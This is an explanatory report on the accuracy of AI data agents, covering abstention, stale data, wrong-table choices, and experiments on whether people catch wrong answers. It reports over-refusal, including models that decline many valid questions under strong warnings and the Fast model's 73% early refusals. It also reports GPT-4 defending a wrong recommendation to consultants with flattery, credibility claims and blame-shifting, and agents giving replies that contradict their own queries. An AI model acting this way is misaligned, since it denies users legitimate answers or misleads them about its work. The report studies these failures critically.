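How often models recognised a flawed question depended heavily on the kind of flaw. With the mild warning, they recognised 97.2% of questions that contradicted themselves, 58.6% of those for which a necessary table or column was missing, 24.2% of ambiguous ones and 19.3% of those with an unclear aim. *Query Carefully* (2025) also reports trouble with ambiguous columns and missing values. Unfortunately, managers are much more likely to ask a vague question, such as "What was our revenue last quarter?", than a self-contradictory one.

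The gap between the two tests may exist because missing information is easier to notice in documents than in a database. If no document mentions a topic, the search returns passages about something else, but a database nearly always has a column that looks close enough to the one needed.

Lin and colleagues used a language model to write the flaws and had people review most of them, but real users make different mistakes. Some of the originals may also be faulty, because auditors have found many errors in BIRD. A model that correctly rejects an ambiguous original loses credit.

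### What declining costs

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its developers then make it more cautious, and it declines 30 of the 40 questions it would have got wrong and 10 of the 60 it would have got right. It now gives 60 answers, of which 50 are right:

50 / 60 ≈ 83%.

Accuracy has risen from 60% to 83%, and the number of wrong answers has dropped from 40 to 10. But the agent now answers only 60% of the questions, and ten people who would have received a correct figure get no answer. A company that published only the 83% would be hiding the drop in questions answered.

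The gain depends entirely on which questions the agent declines. Declining 40 at random would on average have removed 24 right answers and 16 wrong ones, leaving 36 right out of 60, the same 60% as before.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c, the original agent scores 60 − 40c and the cautious one 50 − 10c. The cautious agent therefore scores higher when c is greater than one third, as it surely is for a figure in a board report.

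The *PremiseSQL* results show that stronger warnings can quickly increase the number of valid questions a model declines. If the abstention score is treated as a rate and 20 of 100 questions are flawed, an average model with no warning would decline about four flawed questions and one valid one. The mild warning raises this to about 13 flawed and eight valid questions, which is a reasonable trade-off in many settings. With the strong warning, the model would decline about six more flawed questions but also another 30 valid ones.

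The averages hide large differences between models. With the mild warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 70.6% of flaws and still wrote SQL for 99.5% of the originals, while DeepSeek V3.2 recognised 89.8% but wrote SQL for only 45.5%. Under the strong warning, the largest Qwen3.5 model wrote SQL for only 0.4% of the originals, so its 96.8% score for recognising flaws means little.

### Remedies that act on the data

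The most direct remedy is to stop outdated material from reaching the model. Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026), in *ChurnBench*, simulated a company's software licences, with users, prices and contracts that change from day to day. The agent worked mostly from a stored copy of the data. The researchers checked each wrong answer against the true records at two moments, and called it a freshness error if it had been correct when the copy was last updated. They asked 180 questions under each condition and counted these errors:

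| | Copy first built 1 day earlier | Copy first built 28 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled updates on | 7 | 4 |
| Scheduled updates off | 7 | 45 |

Switching off the updates also cut overall accuracy on the 28-day copy from 65.0% to 36.7%. With updates on, the system refreshed licence assignments daily, prices weekly and contract terms monthly. All four remaining errors came from prices. Contract terms caused none, although the copy's contract data was 29 days old, because contracts rarely changed. A company should therefore schedule updates by how often each kind of data changes, since a single "last updated" rule for the whole warehouse would refresh some tables too often and others too rarely.

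The experiment used one model and one simulated company, so its counts don't predict error rates elsewhere. Even with updates on, about 63 answers were wrong, and only four of them were freshness errors. Most of the others concerned metrics the system had no definition for.

Deleting old notes can also help. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a system in which a model compares each new note with similar stored ones, then rewrites or deletes the old ones. The system answered 98.0% of questions correctly with GLM-4.6, but only 80.7% with a smaller model, which deleted notes it should have kept. Accuracy with GLM-4.6 fell to 81.3% when new notes used a shortened name, because the search missed the older note under the full name, so the system never removed it. For official documents, archiving old versions is safer than deleting them, because someone may later ask what an earlier rule was.

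Ranking sources by date gives a modest gain. Ahmed and colleagues gave the search one current and two outdated documents per question and added a step that favoured newer ones. This cut the rate of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The gain nearly vanished when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top of the ranking. A newer source isn't always more authoritative, so an agent should follow the finance team's policy over a more recent chat message.

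Stating when a rule expired worked far better in the same study. The researchers took 50 reversals, kept the old document unchanged and varied only the date on which the model had to answer. Changing the date alone had little effect on the models' choices. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model switched in 47 cases when the limit appeared in a sentence and in all 50 when it appeared in a small table. Smaller models improved less. The models only had to choose between two options, which is easier than writing an answer from ten retrieved passages. Still, an "in force until" field is easy to add to a policy page or a table description, though someone has to fill it in.

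### Remedies that act on the model

Developers can also try to make the model less likely to accept whatever it retrieves. The easiest step is to remove any blanket instruction to follow retrieved documents, an instruction that roughly doubled the rate of overturned answers in Ahmed and colleagues' test. More elaborate screening has worked less well. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* tested three methods that re-ranked, filtered or restructured the evidence. When outdated sources were present, each scored 62.5%, slightly below the 64.6% that GPT-5.4-mini scored when given all the evidence. Filtering helped with one kind of deliberately misleading document, raising accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6%, but an outdated policy is harder to filter out because it is a genuine document.

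Training models on the same questions paired with many different table designs helps them handle altered databases. Zhang and colleagues gained up to 33 points on some kinds of change this way. Few companies will train their own models, but they can choose newer ones. When given no warning, GPT-5.4 recognised 26.1% of the flaws in *PremiseSQL* and GPT-6.1 Sol 41.7%. Claude Opus improved from 28.1% in version 4.6 to 49.2% in version 5.5, though both newer models still missed more than half of the flaws.

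Another approach separates the decision to stop from writing the query. *LatentRefusal* (2026) proposes a check that uses the model's internal signals to decide whether to allow any SQL. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see those signals. *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (2025) describes a method that detects when the model is uncertain which table to name and halts it. The system then either tries to correct the choice or shows a person the tables in question. For a manager, "Do you want billed or collected revenue?" is much more useful than a refusal, and answering it takes a few seconds. But the method depends on the model being uncertain, and a model that has been given only the outdated page may show no uncertainty.

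## Recorded runs of an agent inside a company

Most of the tests described so far used public data or simulated companies, so researchers could work out the correct answers in advance. In a real company, someone who knows the business has to write the answers, and few companies that have done this have published their results. The most detailed account comes from the online marketplace Thumbtack.

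Kolli and colleagues asked the company's internal analytics agent 50 questions, ten from each of five business areas. They ran every question three times with each of two models, which they call Fast and Reasoning but don't identify, and recorded the full trace of all 300 runs. The agent had the same tools and instructions with both models. Every run started in a fresh session, and the order of the questions was random, so an earlier question couldn't influence a later one.

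The expert answers can list the tables the agent must use and those it must avoid, the dates and filters, the steps of the analysis, an acceptable range for each figure and the claims the reply must not make. The expert responsible for the business area drafted each answer and a second analyst reviewed it, which took a few hours per question. Only the ten finance questions had complete expert answers. For the other 40, the researchers mostly measured what can be checked in a trace without an expert's answer, such as whether a reply contradicts the query behind it.

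### More answers and more errors

The table shows the results for all 50 questions, with 150 runs per model.

| | Fast | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Refused early | 73% | 0% |
| Gave an answer based on real data | 21% | 73% |
| Used up the permitted rounds of tool calls | 0% | 16% |
| Made an implausible numeric claim | 3 runs (2.0%) | 16 runs (10.7%) |
| Gave a reply that contradicted its own query | 8 runs (5.3%) | 11 runs (7.3%) |
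| Average time per run | 41 seconds | 119 seconds |

Reasoning, the stronger model, made implausible claims about five times as often as Fast, but it also gave many more figures that could be wrong. It answered from real data in about 110 runs, compared with about 32 for Fast. If all the implausible claims came from those runs, the rates are about 15% for Reasoning and 9% for Fast. On the same assumption, 10% of Reasoning's replies contradicted the query, compared with 25% of Fast's. Reasoning may therefore have been no more prone to error per answer, but a company that switched to it would still see more bad figures in total.

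The comparison between the two models is also weak because the Fast batch failed a check for signs of a broken set-up, such as login failures or a high rate of refusals. Kolli and colleagues ran this check on each batch before scoring any answers. Their rule is to discard or rerun a batch that fails, but they report the Fast batch's scores anyway. The refusals may have caused the failure, or they may be a symptom of a fault such as missing access to the warehouse. The Reasoning batch passed, so its results are still usable on their own.

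### Different tables on different runs

Kolli and colleagues also compared the three runs of each question. With Reasoning, only one of the 50 questions was stable. On eight questions the figures changed, and on 41 the agent used different tables or interpreted the query differently. With Fast, no question was stable.

The Reasoning model looked up table structures 961 times, compared with 115 for Fast, and exceeded the study's limit on such lookups in 77% of its runs. It didn't lack information about the tables, but its longer searches didn't lead it to settle on the same ones.

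The agent may have answered some of the 41 questions consistently even though it used different tables in different runs. For example, it might check its figure against another table in one run but not in the next, and give the same answer both times. Kolli and colleagues don't report how far the figures differed. They are concerned that a manager may get one coherent answer today and a different one tomorrow, with no sign that the source has changed.

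Three runs can also miss instability. Suppose an agent uses an alternative table with probability p each time it gets a question. The chance that three runs include both tables is

1 − (1 − p)³ − p³.

If p is 10%, the chance of seeing an inconsistency is 27%, so the agent would look consistent about three quarters of the time. The test therefore probably undercounted the unstable questions.

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, tested an Adobe agent that answers questions about the company's products from their documentation. They ran 739 questions ten times each and checked whether the agent found the documentation page that contained the answer. It found the page in 61.5% of all runs. It found the page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, but all ten times for only 50.9%.

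An AI judge then compared every pair of answers to the same question. Ten answers per question make 45 pairs, or 33,255 across the 739 questions, and the judge found that 8,092 of them (24%) didn't convey the same answer. The researchers traced each disagreement to the step where the two runs first differed. That step was most often a search (43.9%). In 20.1% of the cases, the runs differed in how many searches they started at once. For example, when asked about the usage reports in one product, the agent ran four searches in one run and three in another.

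Writing the answer accounted for 18.0%. In 185 pairs, two runs that followed the same steps made directly contradictory factual claims. These results concern documents, not database figures. But a data agent also has to search for its tables, and small differences in the search could lead it to different tables.

### The right revenue from the wrong table

In the Thumbtack revenue comparison described earlier, the agent, running the Reasoning model, came within about 0.3% of the expert's figures, and its monthly trends were close. But it used the wrong table, did not split revenue into projects and revenue per project, and left out the expert's checks on what had driven the change.

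The split matters because the same growth can have different causes. Suppose a company earned $5.0 million last year from 100,000 projects at $50 each, and $5.4 million this year. If it had 108,000 projects at $50 this year, demand is growing. If it had 90,000 projects at $60, customers are leaving or hiring less often, and higher revenue per project is hiding the loss. Revenue rose 8% in both cases, but a manager would respond differently to each.

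This run was not unusual. All 30 finance runs with the Reasoning model ended in a complete and plausible answer, yet 15 used a table other than the source of truth and 27 skipped the required breakdown. The agent never used a table that the experts had explicitly ruled out, so a list of forbidden tables would not have caught any of the 15.

People can reasonably disagree about whether a nearly correct number from the wrong table is a failure. The designated table may not be the only sound one, since a summary table built from it could give the same total, and another expert might have accepted the agent's choice. Kolli and colleagues didn't measure how often their experts agreed with each other, so in some of the 15 runs the agent may have broken a convention without misleading anyone.

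However, a manager can't tell from the answer whether the wrong table happens to give nearly the right figure. Kolli and colleagues knew only because an expert had already worked out the correct one. The error may also grow over time. If the agent's table leaves out a new product that brings in 0.3% of revenue, and that product grows to 5% of revenue, the same query will return a revenue figure that is 5% too low, and the reply will look the same.

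An error of 0.3% is harmless to a manager who wants to know whether revenue was nearer $5 million or $6 million. It matters more when a small difference decides the outcome, such as whether a team gets its bonus. If revenue truly grew 2.0%, and the agent's figure is 0.3% too high for one quarter and 0.3% too low for the other, it will report growth of about 1.4% or 2.6%. Figures in audited accounts also have to come from the designated source, even if another source gives nearly the same number.

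The finance results come from only ten questions at one company. Each question was run three times, so the 15 runs with the wrong table could come from as few as five questions. The questions, the agent and the data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The models are also anonymous, so outsiders can't tell whether a newer one would do better. The study is good evidence that an agent can fail in these ways and still give a plausible answer, but its percentages may not hold elsewhere.

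### Seven layers of failure

Kolli and colleagues sort failures into seven layers and suggest a repair for each, because wrong answers can need different repairs. The last column below gives their measurements with the Reasoning model.

| Layer | Typical failure | Typical repair | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question interpretation | Wrong metric, scope or customer group | Rules for when to ask the user for clarification | No separate rate |
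| Choice of source | Wrong source of truth or metric definition | A ranking of sources and a glossary of metrics | Wrong table in 15 of 30 finance runs |
| SQL and tools | Wrong dates, join, filter or level of detail | Checks on table structure and row counts | 24 of 150 runs used up their tool calls |
| Analytical method | Missing breakdown | Templates with required steps | Breakdown skipped in 27 of 30 finance runs |
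| Reasoning from the results | Unsupported claim about a cause or decision | Checks of other explanations, or review by a person | No separate rate |
| Confidence and grounding | Plausible but wrong figure, or a reply that contradicts the query | Comparison of the reply with the query result | 16 implausible claims and 11 contradictions in 150 runs |
| Repeatability | Different tables, figures or explanations on each run | Repeated runs and fixed routes to data | Tables or interpretation changed on 41 of 50 questions |

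The rows overlap, so their counts can't be added. The revenue run failed on both source and method, though its headline figure was nearly right. The two layers without a rate, interpreting the question and reasoning from the results, are also the hardest for software to grade. Kolli and colleagues relied mainly on automatic checks of the traces and have not yet compared their scoring with experts' grades.

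They argue that giving the agent better definitions would fix only part of the problem. An agent can ignore a definition it has read, as the coding agent in Omni's test did, so the company's software also has to require each step and confirm from the trace that the agent did it. The Thumbtack agent had no semantic layer during the test, so the study can't show how many of the failures one would have prevented.

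### Why benchmarks find fewer wrong tables

By contrast, Ma and colleagues attributed only 11% of wrong answers in the Data Agent Benchmark to a poor choice of data. That 11% is a share of failed runs, whereas the 50% at Thumbtack is a share of all finance runs. The benchmark's three agents failed on about 48% of their attempts, so a poor choice of data caused roughly 5% of all attempts to fail.

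Part of the remaining gap comes from the grading. The benchmark checks the final answer, so a run that gets the right number from the wrong table counts as a success, while at Thumbtack it counts as a wrong choice of source.

The rest probably depends on how many tables seem to hold the same metric. Anthropic says confusion between such tables is by far the most common failure of its own agent. A large number of tables isn't enough to confuse an agent. The benchmark's stock market dataset has 2,754 tables, and each of the three agents got at least 80% of its attempts right on that dataset's five questions.

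Anthropic let the agent search thousands of past queries written by analysts and confirmed that it read them before answering. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. For about 80% of the questions the agent got wrong, the past queries contained the answer, but the agent couldn't connect it to the question.

Kolli and colleagues don't say how many overlapping tables Thumbtack has, so the best evidence on duplicates comes from experiments. For *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Arık and colleagues at Google took five BIRD databases with six to 13 tables each and added staging and test copies, damaged versions and partial tables until each had 108 to 208. They then scored how well a system chose the necessary tables and no others, with 100 as a perfect score.

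An agent that read the tables' descriptions and checked their contents scored 95.8 on the original databases and 93.5 on the ones crowded with near-duplicate tables. Similarity search scored 30.0 on the crowded databases, partly because it always returned ten tables, usually more than the question needed. Both methods had access to descriptions of the copies, such as "Clean PROD version" and "Dirty STG version". The near-duplicates therefore did little harm when the descriptions were clear and the agent reasoned about them, but many companies have never written such descriptions.

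*SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026), by another Google team with some of the same members, simulates how duplicate tables build up in a company. Events such as a system upgrade or an audit leave old copies behind. The largest simulated company, a coffee chain, has about 1,400 tables, and on 68% of its tasks redundant copies sit beside the correct table. Claude Opus 5.5 still got 89.2% of its answers right when it could search the tables and documents, but only 54.3% on the same tasks when it had no documents. The documents helped this much because 91% of the facts an agent needed named the exact table, column or code.

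Some choices were hard even with the documents. One question asked how many Bronze members the coffee chain's loyalty scheme had on 21 August 2026. On 26 August, the company moved some members to other tiers and overwrote their old tiers in its main membership table. A separate history table kept the old tiers. Opus counted 880 members from the main table in all 12 of its runs, but the correct figure was 826.

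In two of the runs, the agent found the history table but didn't query it. The software that produced the answer key made the same mistake at first, and the researchers' system corrected it only by checking a log of every event in the simulation. This answer would have counted as stable in a test like Thumbtack's.

Sometimes the only clue to the right source is in the records themselves. In *Era by Eon* (2026), another benchmark, two sales systems, Salesforce and HubSpot, list different amounts and closing dates for the same deal. The agent has to report the amount the company committed to in its forecast. In such questions, the clue may be a field naming the official system or the date a project was last changed. An agent that stops at the first matching record may return a real figure that the company doesn't use.

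### Error rates at other companies

*Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (Chen, Bundele and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts judged 53% of a LinkedIn chatbot's responses to an internal set of questions correct or close to correct. The chatbot writes SQL for employees and has more than 300 weekly users. LinkedIn has millions of tables, many with overlapping contents, and regularly retires old ones. The right answer can also depend on who is asking. For example, "click-through rate" means different things to the notifications and search teams, so the chatbot guesses the user's product area from their position in the company.

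LinkedIn's chatbot also often wrote queries that the database would accept but that didn't properly answer the question. According to *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, giving the chatbot a store of table descriptions, past queries and company notes raised the share of valid queries from about 66% to 96%, and the rate of invented tables and columns fell from about 23% to 1%. But only about 48% of responses were correct or nearly so, up from 9%, which means at least 48% of responses contained a valid query that was wrong.

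Chen and colleagues at LinkedIn also cite a figure from Uber, whose tool chose tables that overlapped by only 50% with the correct ones. Both companies' figures date from 2025 or earlier, and parts of LinkedIn's chatbot used GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so current models would probably do better. Uber's figure is still useful because it measures table choice directly, and it supports the same conclusion as Thumbtack's.

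Anthropic's figure of about 95% is much higher but harder to interpret. The company tests its agent on prepared questions with known answers. Claude generates some of the questions from existing dashboards, and people check them. Anthropic recommends a score near 100% on such tests but warns that even this doesn't show how accurate the agent is in everyday use. The score also depends on written guidance about the company's data, which needs constant maintenance. Without this guidance, the agent never scored above 21%. When staff let it go out of date soon after launch, accuracy fell from about 95% to about 65% within a month.

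To track accuracy in everyday use, Peng and Zhao count how often Anthropic's employees give an answer a thumbs-down or reply with a correction. They don't publish this correction rate, and it could be much lower than the error rate. If an agent gave 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and users noticed and flagged ten of the mistakes, the correction rate would be 1% and the error rate 5%. The correction rate would also fall if users trusted the agent more and checked its answers less, even if the answers were no better.

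## Experiments on whether people catch wrong answers

A correction rate like Anthropic's includes only the mistakes that users notice. To find out how many they miss, researchers have to show people AI answers and record what they do with them.

### Executives and a share price

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), an article in *Harvard Business Review*, describes an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. Everyone looked at a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the forecast with peers or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Both groups then forecast again.

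In *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), executives who consulted ChatGPT and executives who talked to peers started from similar forecasts. The ChatGPT group then raised its forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while the peer group lowered its forecasts by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts proved less accurate than its original ones, and the peer group's revised forecasts proved more accurate.

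The researchers treated a forecast with decimals as a sign of overconfidence. Decimals became more common after people consulted ChatGPT and less common after a discussion. This measure is indirect, because someone may have copied a precise number from the chatbot without feeling more confident in it. People could copy numbers from data agents in the same way, since these agents can also give precise wrong answers. The health insurer's agent, for example, gave its wrong readmission rate to one decimal place.

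The result about optimism is stronger than the result about accuracy. Chance alone is unlikely to explain why two randomly chosen groups of this size moved in opposite directions, but accuracy depended on one share price on one day. The people who lowered their forecasts became more accurate, so the price presumably ended up below what most had expected. If Nvidia's share price had jumped that month, the ChatGPT group might have been more accurate. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered their forecasts alone, so it can't separate the effect of consulting ChatGPT from the effect of missing the discussion.

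The experiment asked for a forecast, so nobody could look up the right answer at the time, and the version of ChatGPT it used had no live market data. Most questions that managers put to a data agent, such as what last quarter's revenue was, have answers already in the company's data warehouse. The experiment is good evidence that a fluent answer can change experienced managers' views, but it didn't test whether they would spot a wrong figure.

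### Puzzles with an assistant that errs on purpose

Shaw and Nave (2026), two researchers at the Wharton School, planted errors in three experiments with 1,372 people, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. The experiments used puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

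Each person got seven puzzles. Some people could open a chat window with an assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o, whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, people opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and incorrect advice 79.8% of the time. The table shows the share of puzzles people solved, including puzzles where they had access to the assistant but didn't use it.

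| | No assistant | Assistant gives right answers | Assistant gives wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 79.8% overstates the damage. Without an assistant, people got more than half of the puzzles wrong anyway, so many who followed the wrong advice would have made the same mistake by themselves. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles, but people consulted the assistant on only 52.8% of them. If it had no effect on the others, each 100 consultations cost

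14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27

correct answers. So about a third of the people who followed wrong advice gave up an answer they would have got right.

People were also more confident with the assistant, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% without it. Confidence wasn't reliably lower among people who had received more wrong answers. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked about confidence after every puzzle and found no difference between puzzles with right advice and puzzles with wrong advice. A manager may therefore feel as sure of an agent's figure when it is wrong as when it is right.

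The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. Their accuracy without help was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for people with no limit. The time limit had no clear effect on how often people followed wrong advice (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without). But among people who regularly used the assistant, those with the time limit solved only 12.1% of the puzzles on which it was wrong, while those without a limit solved 20.4%.

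In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people who got neither pay nor feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often than the others did.

People who got pay and feedback did much better when the advice was wrong, but they also did much better unaided. Wrong advice left them 18.7 points below their unaided score, compared with 11.7 points for the unpaid group. The comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle unaided. Still, the results don't show that pay and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice, only that people who had them did better in every condition.

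Companies would also struggle to reproduce the feedback, because a manager who accepts a wrong revenue figure usually hears nothing soon afterward that would make them more careful. The experiment combined pay and feedback, so the effect of pay alone is unknown.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

Wrong advice can also make people answer when they would otherwise have admitted they didn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let people decline to answer. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, and an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered the questions incorrectly almost every time. Stronger models often answered several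 of them correctly.

Across the conditions with no money at stake, people without the AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. In one experiment, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

In three of the experiments, some people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The table gives the results of the first experiment in which they were reminded of these terms before every question. The wrong answers are what remains after subtracting the other two rows.

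| | No AI | AI on request | No AI, money at stake | AI on request, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Declined | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Wrong | 40% | 87% | 32% | 76% |

Access to the AI replaced most "I don't know" answers with wrong ones. It also lowered the share of right answers. When offered money, people with the AI declined to answer a little more often and consulted it less, on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27.

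With these payments, a person should decline whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. On average, people with the AI lost about 6 cents per question, while those without it lost about half a cent. The people with the AI probably misjudged their chances of being right. In another experiment with the same payments, people with the AI reported an average confidence of 73.5%, which would justify answering.

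Someone who doubts the 10-cent ball can find the mistake by adding up the prices, but nobody can work out the colour of a uniform in a film or the total of last quarter's refunds just by thinking. The film experiments may therefore be a better guide than the puzzles to how people treat an agent's figure. However, Marcoccia and colleagues used an AI that was almost always wrong, and they point out that nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

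### Why accepting the answer can be rational

Most people who use an AI tool have found it right more often than wrong, so following its advice is often sensible. Shaw and Nave write that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore designed their questions to distinguish careless reliance from a sensible division of labour.

Their own data support this view. In the first experiment the assistant was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, more than the 45.8% that people solved alone. Suppose people solve a share U of the puzzles unaided, R when the advice is right and W when it is wrong. Access to the assistant then improves their accuracy if the assistant is right more often than

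(U − W) / (R − W).

In the first experiment, the assistant would have to be right more than about 36% of the time to help people, which is (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5). For the people who got pay and feedback in the third experiment, the threshold is about 53%. The better someone does alone, the more reliable the assistant has to be to help them. Both percentages assume that people would follow a more reliable assistant about as often as they followed this one.

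A manager can't work out last quarter's revenue alone, so almost any agent would beat a guess. The real alternative is to check the figure with an analyst or against a dashboard, which takes time. Let p be the chance that the agent is right, d the share of errors that a check catches, L the cost of acting on an error and k the cost of the check. Checking pays if

(1 − p) × d × L > k.

If the agent is right 95% of the time and a check catches every error, checking an answer is worthwhile when an error would waste more than 20 times as much work as the check takes. A 15-minute check is therefore worthwhile if an error would waste more than five hours of work. A figure in a board report meets that threshold, but a figure for a passing remark in a meeting does not. A manager who accepts most answers unchecked may be acting reasonably, but about one in 20 of the unchecked figures they pass on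 will be wrong.

In the second puzzle experiment, people who had 30 seconds and regularly used the assistant solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right, more than double the share that people with the same limit solved alone.

The weak point is that the manager has to know p. When Anthropic's agent fell to about 65% accuracy because its guidance was out of date, a perfect check would have been worthwhile once an error cost about three times as much as the check. But the answers would have looked no different, so someone who already trusted the agent would have had no reason to start checking. The chance of an error also varies by question, since an agent is more likely to get a vaguely worded metric wrong than a count of stores. In the puzzle experiments, the assistant erred at random, so participants could not learn which kinds of answer to doubt.

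### Consultants who questioned the answer

A 2023 experiment with consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used a task closer to business analysis. The consultants used company data and interviews to write to the chief executive of a fictional clothing company, recommending one brand for investment. Those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to recommend the correct brand than those who did not. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence of how current models would affect performance on the same task.

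The findings on what happened when the consultants doubted GPT-4 may be less out of date. Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues studied logs of BCG employees working on a problem of this kind. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article from the business school where Kellogg teaches, that 72 of them tried to validate the model's suggestions and that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts in all. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, which probably includes everyone in the study, not only those who challenged the model.

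When a consultant asked for justification, GPT-4's replies usually defended the original recommendation. The first replies added statistics and other supporting material. If the consultant persisted, the replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. After further questions, they also included claims about GPT-4's credibility and stressed its partnership with the consultant. Some replies shifted the blame, for example by stating that the consultant had provided no financial data.

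The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the model was OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 and doubts that the task had one correct answer. If it didn't, a model that stands by its recommendation may only be defending its answer as a business student would against a professor's criticism. This doubt matters less for data questions, because most have a correct answer once somebody has settled the definition. The objection about the model's age is harder to dismiss, since newer models may respond to a challenge quite differently.

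Walsh's account also doesn't give the share of consultants who ended up accepting a wrong recommendation. The study is better evidence about how one model replied to doubts than about how many people the model persuaded.

Asking an agent "Are you sure?" is a weak check. An agent that has chosen the wrong revenue table can justify its choice at length with more figures from the same table. Asking again in a new conversation may produce the same mistake, as it often did in Argo-Bench. To check the answer, a manager needs evidence from outside the conversation.

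### Analysts who can read the query

People who know SQL can check an answer by reading the query behind it, if the tool shows it. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) tested whether this helps them catch wrong answers in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*. They recruited 20 data analysts, business-intelligence professionals and graduate students, all of whom knew at least basic SQL. Ten wrote their own queries in Snowflake's ordinary editor. The other ten used a commercial tool in which GPT-4o drafted a query that they could read, edit and run. Everyone answered the same 12 questions from BIRD, with hints that named the relevant columns.

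People who used the AI tool took 31% less time per question than those who wrote their own SQL, but they got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64%. With only ten people in each group, this gap could be chance, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 39 points worse to two points better. One participant's tool timed out on 11 of the 12 questions, and without that person the tool group's score rises to 50%. Because the tool group worked faster, it still produced about as many correct answers per hour as the other group, 4.6 compared with 4.2.

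These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version reported the opposite result in the accuracy comparison, but Ipeirotis and Zheng later found that they couldn't trace its figures to graded submissions. They regraded every query from the raw data and withdrew the old result.

Most of the wrong answers in both groups came from queries that ran normally and returned a believable result. These silent errors made up 34 of the 120 answers given with the AI tool (28%) and 26 of the 120 given without it (22%). The people with the tool gave 22 more wrong answers in total, including ten more timeouts and similar failures, which anybody would notice, and eight more silent errors.

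One question asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people with the tool submitted a query that searched for the letters "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Douglas Adams and other authors with that surname. The query returned 39, but the correct answer was 21. All four could see the query, and the hint had included the pattern to use.

Eleven participants recorded usable commentary while they worked. On tasks where people using the AI tool said something positive, such as that a query looked right, 10 of 23 answers were wrong. On tasks where people writing their own SQL made such remarks, 26 of 75 answers were wrong. Positive remarks did not reliably predict a correct answer in either group, so people are also poor judges of queries they wrote themselves.

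Ipeirotis and Zheng's study can't show how many errors people caught, because the tool didn't save the model's first draft. A correct final answer may come from a draft that was already right or from a wrong one that the user repaired. They write that their data "leave open whether anyone" would catch a plausible but wrong query. They also paid everyone a flat $100, so participants lost no money by submitting an answer they hadn't checked. They didn't test people who can't read SQL.

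### Which changes to the interface help

Ipeirotis and Zheng recommend that tools keep the SQL visible, but they call this a hypothesis. Their participants could see the SQL throughout and still submitted 34 silent errors. A fair test would give two groups the same wrong answers and show the SQL to only one group.

Ipeirotis and Zheng review earlier studies in which explaining the query had mixed results. SQLucid, a 2024 system, puts a plain-language explanation beside the SQL, highlights the matching parts and lets the user edit them. In a test with 30 people, SQLucid users completed 85% of the tasks correctly, compared with 67% for users of DIY, which splits a query into steps and runs them on a small sample of data, and 56% for users of MISP, which asks people to confirm columns and conditions.

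The gain of 18 to 29 points is large, but the test compared SQLucid with other aids, not with bare SQL. It also measured task completion, which involves both noticing an error and repairing it. SQLucid's users were more confident, at 6.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.3 for DIY and 3.8 for MISP. That confidence is good when the answers are right, but it could make users less likely to question the remaining errors.

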